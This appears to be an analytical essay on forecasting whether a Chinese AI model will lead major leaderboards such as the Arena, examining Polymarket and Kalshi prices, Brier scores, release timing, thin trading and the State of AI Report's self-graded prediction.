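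The criticism of Leahy's remark is fair, because the remark was far too strong, but it is weaker as a judgement on forecasters. The author picked the quotations because they looked wrong, and none came with a probability or a date, so nobody can give them a Brier score. People who did give numbers before R1 were less dismissive. RAND's crowd gave a 24% chance of a Chinese model being in the Arena's top three, and half of the Metaculus forecasts put China less than a year behind on large training runs. If these forecasters made a mistake, it was probably treating computing power as a closer guide to ability than it turned out to be.

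### From the gap to first place

State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* argues that whether a Chinese lab overtakes the American ones now depends on when each releases its models. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, had predicted that a Chinese lab would pass them on a major leaderboard. The paper notes that R1 beat o1 on three tests by less than a percentage point each, and it estimates that Chinese labs are about one release cycle behind. The comparison makes R1 look closer to the frontier than it was, because OpenAI had already announced o3. The point about timing is still sound, and the effect of timing can be roughly estimated.

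If a Chinese laboratory always stays four months behind, its best model matches the best American model of four months ago. It can draw level only if no American company has released a better model since, and to lead alone it must also move ahead of its own trend. On Epoch's index, o3 set a record in April 2025, and Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had each set a new one by 18 November. The longest gap between records was 84 days, so a laboratory four months behind would never have drawn level in that period.

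Four new records in 216 days is an average of one every 1.8 months. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of no new record in $d$ months is $e^{-d/1.8}$.

| Constant gap | Chance of being level at a given moment |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 33% |
| 4 months | 11% |
| 7 months | 2% |

The chance that another country takes first place rises steeply as the American lead shrinks, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the true gap is closer to Raschka's figure or to Epoch's long-run average. Questions that count first place at any time in a year deserve higher probabilities than these estimates. The United States also has several leading companies, and all of them would have to be slow at the same time for another country to pass them.

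Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came close to leading Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It scored 55 when it was released on 23 October 2026, as Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58. If Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 a few weeks later, Kimi would have been first, though probably not for long, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 seventeen days after Kimi came out. By 4 December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

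That near miss would not have settled the Polymarket or Kalshi questions, which depend on the Arena, where Chinese models ranked much lower. Companies also choose when to release their models, which affects who ranks first. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so an American company that lost first place might be able to take it back within days by releasing one. But American releases could also slow down. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories stop at common limits until they can monitor their models better. If American companies did so and Chinese ones did not, the time between American releases would grow, and a Chinese model could take first place even if Chinese companies worked no faster than before.

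## Prices in 2026, results so far, and how far to trust them

The main bets are settled by the Arena's overall text ranking, in which no Chinese model has yet taken sole first place. Polymarket's question for 2025 drew 893 traders and $338,000 in trades, by Struct's count, and resolved No. Kalshi's 2025 version also resolved No. For 2026, Polymarket opened two questions, with deadlines in June and December, and Kalshi renewed its own.

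| Question: a Chinese model in first place | Date of price | Chance of Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, during 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 3% | No |
| Polymarket, by 30 June 2026 | Mid-May 2026 | 2% | No |
| Polymarket, by 31 December 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 8% | Open |
| Kalshi, during 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 12% | Open |
| Polymarket, by 31 December 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | 6–8% | Open |

The 2025 price comes from Robinhood, which resells Kalshi's contract, and the 2026 Kalshi price comes from Solflare. The mid-May price for the June question comes from a copy of Polymarket's page. For the December question, the May price comes from Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Polymarket, and the mid-June trades come from Struct.

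The two Polymarket prices from May are consistent. A Chinese model that led alone before the end of June would have settled both questions as Yes, so the 8% for December includes the 2% for June. Traders therefore put the chance of this first happening in the second half of the year at roughly 6%, or about 1% a month. The 2% for the six weeks to the end of June is a similar rate.

Traders' forecasts of 8% in May and 6–8% in June could differ only because time passed, so the difference is no sign that they lost faith in China. If the chance is spread evenly over the time left, an 8% forecast on 18 May falls to 7% after a month without a Chinese lead, and to about 1% by 5 December if there is still none. The June trades came before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so they can't reflect that model or its successor. But the best Chinese model was only 22nd for text in late November, so there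 is little reason to go above 1% now.

More recent prices bear on China only indirectly. On 13 October, 吳 reported on the market for which company would have the best model at the end of October. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together had about 97%, leaving roughly 3% for all other companies, including xAI and every Chinese company.

### One result in July, graded two ways

In 2025, the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would lead a major leaderboard, and gave the Arena and Artificial Analysis as examples. The publisher's announcement, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), shortened the prediction to "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) records that the report graded the prediction a "Hit" in October 2026.

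Kimi K3 entered the Arena's ranking for building web pages in first place on 16 July, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. That is a clear lead, equivalent to winning about 57% of votes between the two. The previous model from Moonshot, K3's developer, had been 18th. K3 did well on broader measures but did not lead them. It tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts it third on Artificial Analysis's index.

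A week before K3 came out, State of AI Report had a stricter standard on its website: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." The result had to show broad ability and survive routine leaderboard updates. K3 came first on one kind of task, which the graders themselves noted was "not overall or sustained model supremacy", and by late November the best Chinese model was ninth on the same ranking. The grade is defensible under the original wording, since the web ranking is arguably a major leaderboard, but not under the early July standard. Polymarket and Kalshi paid traders nothing for the same event.

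The grade also helps show how the June question resolved. If a Chinese model had led the overall ranking in the first half of the year, the graders would surely have cited that instead.

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, so its grades are not independent. It marked this prediction correct, one of two among the ten it graded in 2026. It gave no probability for the prediction, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. In earlier years it had marked 31 of 59 predictions correct, and a reader who trusted that record would have given this one slightly better than even odds. In May and June, traders gave 8% to 12% odds to the harder event of leading overall.

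### Scoring the forecasts

Six of the forecasts on China with a known result can be scored. Each score uses whichever price or crowd forecast is still on record, so some date from months before the deadline and others from days before.

| Forecast | Chance of Yes | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: a Chinese model in the top three within a year (23 January 2025) | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
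| Metaculus: a Chinese model above all of OpenAI's (12 March 2025) | 26.1% | No | 0.07 |
| Manifold: a Chinese rival to o3 by February (early January 2025) | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Polymarket: DeepSeek first on 28 February (about 30 January 2025) | 5% | No | 0.003 |
| Kalshi: a Chinese model first in 2025 (17 December 2025) | 3% | No | 0.001 |
| Polymarket: a Chinese model first by June (mid-May 2026) | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

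The crowds' average score is 0.10, where 0 is perfect. A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, and one who always ruled out a Chinese success would have scored 0.17. The crowds beat the second forecaster only because of RAND's question. If R1 had ranked fourth and nothing had followed it, the crowds would have averaged 0.03 and that forecaster would have scored 0. The comparison is weak evidence of anyone's skill, because one model's ranking could have reversed it.

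RAND's score of 0.49 doesn't prove its forecast was bad either. If the true chance was 30%, a forecaster who said 30% would score 0.49 three times in ten and 0.09 the rest of the time.

What one would really like to know is whether these forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they put at 8% happen about 8% of the time. That takes a lot of questions. Suppose the true chance is always 8% and the questions are independent. The chance that all of $n$ questions resolve No is then

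$$0.92^n$$

and this falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches 36. Even an unbroken run of 35 Noes would therefore not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that 8% was the right price. For a price of 2% the number is 149. Polymarket and Kalshi each ask about a Chinese lead once or twice a year.

The questions are also far from independent. If a Chinese model had clearly led the Arena in November 2025, the Polymarket and Kalshi questions for that year would both have resolved Yes, as would most similar questions. The two No results from Polymarket and Kalshi therefore amount to little more than one observation. Adding platforms with the same question gives more prices to compare but hardly any more evidence on calibration.

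Some forecasts also never get scored because the question is voided. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek’s highest scoring* (2025) opened in May 2025 and was about DeepSeek's best score at the end of that year, but an administrator later voided it. The reason may have been a change in the index's scale. R1 had 60 points when the question opened, while the best model in the world had 58 in October 2026, so Artificial Analysis must have made the index harder in between. Such a change affects questions about who ranks first less than questions about a score.

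### Few traders and small bets

By mid-June, the December 2026 question had attracted 195 traders and $25,000, according to Struct. Of the 25 latest trades on the China question, 14 were for less than $10 and the largest was for $164. On 18 May, Orrery showed no trades in the previous 24 hours. The June question had attracted more money, about $250,000 in all, but only $72 of it was traded in a 24-hour period in early June, according to Accrue. Polymarket's question on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had drawn $1.9 million by mid-June, about 76 times as much as the December question.

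With so little trading, small price movements mean nothing. In May the best offer to buy a Yes share on the December question was two cents below the best offer to sell one, so the 8% was a range from about 7% to 9%. In June, Yes shares traded at both 6 and 7 cents within two days, depending partly on whether the buyer or the seller was in more of a hurry. One person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved the price by more than that. Orrery itself advises readers to treat the figure as "a soft estimate".

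Thin trading also helps explain why Kalshi's price was 12% while Polymarket's was about 8%. In a busy market, someone would buy Yes on Polymarket for 8 cents and No on Kalshi for about 88. The pair costs 96 cents and pays a dollar if both exchanges settle the same way, which is a profit of about 4%, before fees, after nearly seven months. But the trader could lose all 96 cents, because the exchanges treat a tie between two Chinese companies differently. The four-point difference is therefore too small to make the trade worthwhile, and it doesn't show that Kalshi's traders thought more highly of Chinese laboratories.

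### Money that has to wait

Prices for unlikely events tend to be too high when the deadline is far away. In mid-June, a No share on the December question cost 92 cents. A trader who was certain of No could make 8 cents, or 8.7%, but had to leave the money there until the end of the year, and a less certain trader would expect to make less.

Suppose traders want a return of $r$ over the whole period before they will tie up their money. If $q$ is the price of No, the chance of Yes at which they are just willing to buy is

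$$p = 1 - q(1 + r)$$

With $q$ at 0.92 and no return required, $p$ is 8%, the chance people usually read from the market. If traders want a 2% return for waiting, $p$ is about 6%. If they want 4%, it is about 4%, half the quoted chance. An 8% price in June is therefore compatible with a belief of 4% to 8%. The correction can only lower the estimated chance of a Chinese lead, and it is only a few percentage points, so it could not turn a 40% price into 20%.

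The effect of the wait should fade as the deadline approaches, but Kalshi's 2025 contract was at 3 cents two weeks before the end. A buyer of No at 97 cents could have made 3% in those two weeks, so the wait doesn't explain that price. Fees and the one-cent price step explain some of it. Some people also like betting on long shots. Of the last 25 trades that Struct lists on Polymarket's 2025 question, 23 were purchases of Yes at a tenth of a cent, and the largest of these cost 46 cents in total. One trader on the other side put up $2,060 to earn $2.06.

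The price may also miss what insiders know, because Kalshi bars anyone who holds "material, non-public information" on the question from trading, according to the terms that Solflare reproduces. This presumably covers a Moonshot engineer who knows how the next model performs and when it will come out. The rule protects other traders from betting against insiders. But first place depends heavily on release dates, and if people obey the rule, the price reflects only outsiders' guesses about those dates.

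### Who is on the list

Another weakness of markets that offer one contract per company is that the winner may not be listed. Kalshi has such a market on which company will lead LiveBench's coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. It has nine contracts, and all nine pay nothing if an unlisted company comes first, as 商傳媒 reported in August. Their fair prices should therefore add up to less than a dollar. If an unlisted company has a 10% chance of winning, they should add up to 90 cents, and a reader who scales them up to total 100% will overrate every listed company.

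Abacus.AI had no contract, although its Smaug-Agentic model was only about 3.5 points behind the leader. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had contracts, but nobody was bidding on them. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was the best-placed Chinese model that 商傳媒 mentions, may not have had a contract. The article names only some of the nine listed companies, and Moonshot isn't one of those it names. If it didn't have a contract, adding up the Chinese contracts would give a figure near zero that left out the strongest Chinese contender.

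The article compares Kalshi's traders with a panel of eight. Traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while the panel's median forecast was 35.0% for Anthropic, 36.7% for OpenAI and 9.5% for a company not on the list. The panelists may have been AI models rather than people. 商傳媒 calls them experts, but its name for the group, "AI 評審團", could mean either a panel on AI or a panel of AIs. Seven of the eight gave the same reason, that OpenAI had not yet released a Codex-branded model in its GPT-5.6 series, and language models working from the same briefing might agree in this way. Nine days earlier, the same outlet had also run a story comparing three AI models' forecasts of the Japanese stock market. This evidence is not conclusive, but if the panel did consist of models, their eight answers may amount to little more than one opinion, and they are not evidence that human experts disagreed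 with the traders.

### What the prices are good for

Despite these faults, a market price has a date and is tied to written rules, and the traders who set it lose money if it is wrong. The remarks about China that LessWrong users argued over had none of these properties. The State of AI Report's prediction had a deadline and a public grade, but its authors could decide afterwards how much a "major leaderboard" had to cover. Polymarket's traders could not count a win at building web pages as a win for text.

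The distortions are also limited in size. Thin trading can move the price on the December question by a few points and tied-up money by a few more, but neither could make an even contest look like 8%. Anyone who thought the contest was even could have bought Yes shares in May for 8 cents each, which would pay twelve and a half times the stake if a Chinese model took the lead. Open offers on the two sides of the market totaled $11,200, enough to allow a bet of some size, but hardly anyone placed one in the following month.
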